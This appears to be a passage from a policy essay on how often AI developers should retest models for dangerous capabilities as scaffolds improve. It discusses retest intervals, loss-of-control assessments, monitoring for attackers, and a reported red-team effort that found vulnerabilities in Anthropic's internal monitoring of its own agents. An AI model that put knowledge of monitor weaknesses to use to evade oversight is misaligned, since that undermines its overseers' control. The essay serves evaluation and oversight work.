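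**Regular retests.** The interval between tests determines how long a dangerous improvement can go unnoticed. Suppose a developer tests a model every τ months and needs r months to run the tests and respond. If a dangerous scaffold is equally likely to appear at any time, the delay before the developer has responded is τ/2 + r months on average and τ + r at worst. If testing and responding take one month, retesting every three months instead of every six cuts the average delay from four months to two and a half, and the maximum from seven months to four.

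Shorter intervals between assessments can be expensive. A developer with eight models on the market would have to run 32 assessments a year instead of 16 if the interval fell from six months to three. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. At that length, 32 assessments would take at least 640 business days of testing, although several teams could work at once.

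An alternative is to assess a whole company at regular intervals instead of focusing on a single model. METR (2025) announced that it would do this for the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes how developers could work with METR to produce evidence about their internal AI agents and how much those agents speed up AI research. These assessments would catch changes in how a company uses its models, including better internal scaffolds, but they aren't designed to detect what customers or criminals have built.

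Publishing assessments regularly doesn't ensure that each one is convincing. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded in the original version of its review that the report did not adequately support this claim.

**Retests after new scaffolds.** A developer that wants to retest after a scaffold changes needs a way to detect the change. Inspect, AISI's testing framework, makes this easier because testers record the tools and the rest of the setup in files that they can compare with earlier versions. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that this record doesn't show whether an agent extended its own abilities during a run. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote new tools for individual ARC-AGI-3 games.

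They also admit having no principled way to distinguish ordinary reasoning from building a new tool. An agent that writes a software test is just programming, but once it runs the test, it has a new way to check its work. If the developer had to retest the agent after every such step, testing would never end.

A workable rule would probably have the developer run a small set of difficult tasks in each popular new scaffold, and repeat the full assessment only if the score rose by more than, say, half the safety margin. This would still miss private scaffolds like GTG-1002's.

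**Monitoring.** A developer that monitors its service can look for attacks and cut off the attackers' access, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, without having to predict which scaffold they will use. But monitoring also needs testing. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that outside testers can find weaknesses the developer has missed. It doesn't show how well Anthropic detects attacks by customers, because the systems tested watch the company's own agents.

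A developer that has published the weights loses this remedy completely. Worrying retest results could still help defenders prepare, or lead the developer to withhold its next model's weights.

### The case for relying on the test before release

There are good arguments against spending much effort on retesting old models. One is that a newer model often overtakes an old model with a better scaffold. GPT-5.2 roughly matched Poetiq's system for Gemini 3 Pro within weeks. In the experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet solved 85 to 89% of the tasks and Claude Haiku solved 44 to 49%, while changing the feedback the agent received had no detectable effect. The choice of model explained about half of the variation in the results. (The agents all had the same tools, though, and the study was too small to rule out an effect of feedback, so it doesn't show that a new scaffold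 would help less than a new model.)

An older model may add little risk if attackers can use a better one that its developer has just tested. This holds only if the better model is at least as easy to misuse. The hacking operations that Anthropic found used its weaker models, not Fable or Mythos. A better scaffold for an older, less protected model could therefore matter even when a much stronger model is available.

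Another objection is that retesting an old model often takes time from the same people who need to test the next one, and a hurried test can be misleading. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scoring program, it rejected 23 of 50 solutions they knew to be correct, and they had to fix it before they could trust the results. Anthropic also found that its original three-month schedule encouraged frequent tests rather than thorough ones.

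This is a strong argument against repeating every test on every model, but some tests are cheap. AISI's hacking runs averaged about $10 each in 2026, so a developer could try a new scaffold on a few dozen tasks for several hundred dollars. Laboratory studies of biological risk take far longer and cost far more. A developer could reasonably retest often for hacking and less often for biological risk, where a new scaffold is also less likely to remove the main obstacles.

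The best argument for concentrating on the test before release is that it informs the decision to publish the model's weights, which may be impossible to reverse. METR's January 2025 argument favours earlier tests even for models that stay on a company's own computers, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as the company has trained them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can prove a model safe, but agree that tests can show "the latest point at which action must be taken".

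This is a good reason to put most of the effort into the first assessment, but it doesn't keep the result valid. A single assessment may be enough for a model that scores far below the danger threshold and that its developer will withdraw within a few months. A single assessment is much harder to justify for a model that scores just below the threshold and will stay on sale for two years.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so the developer of an open-weight model close to the threshold could first offer it only through an interface. The developer could then see how much outsiders' scaffolds improve the model before deciding whether to release the weights. This would show what scaffolds can add in the first few months, but not what people could do by retraining the model once they had the weights.
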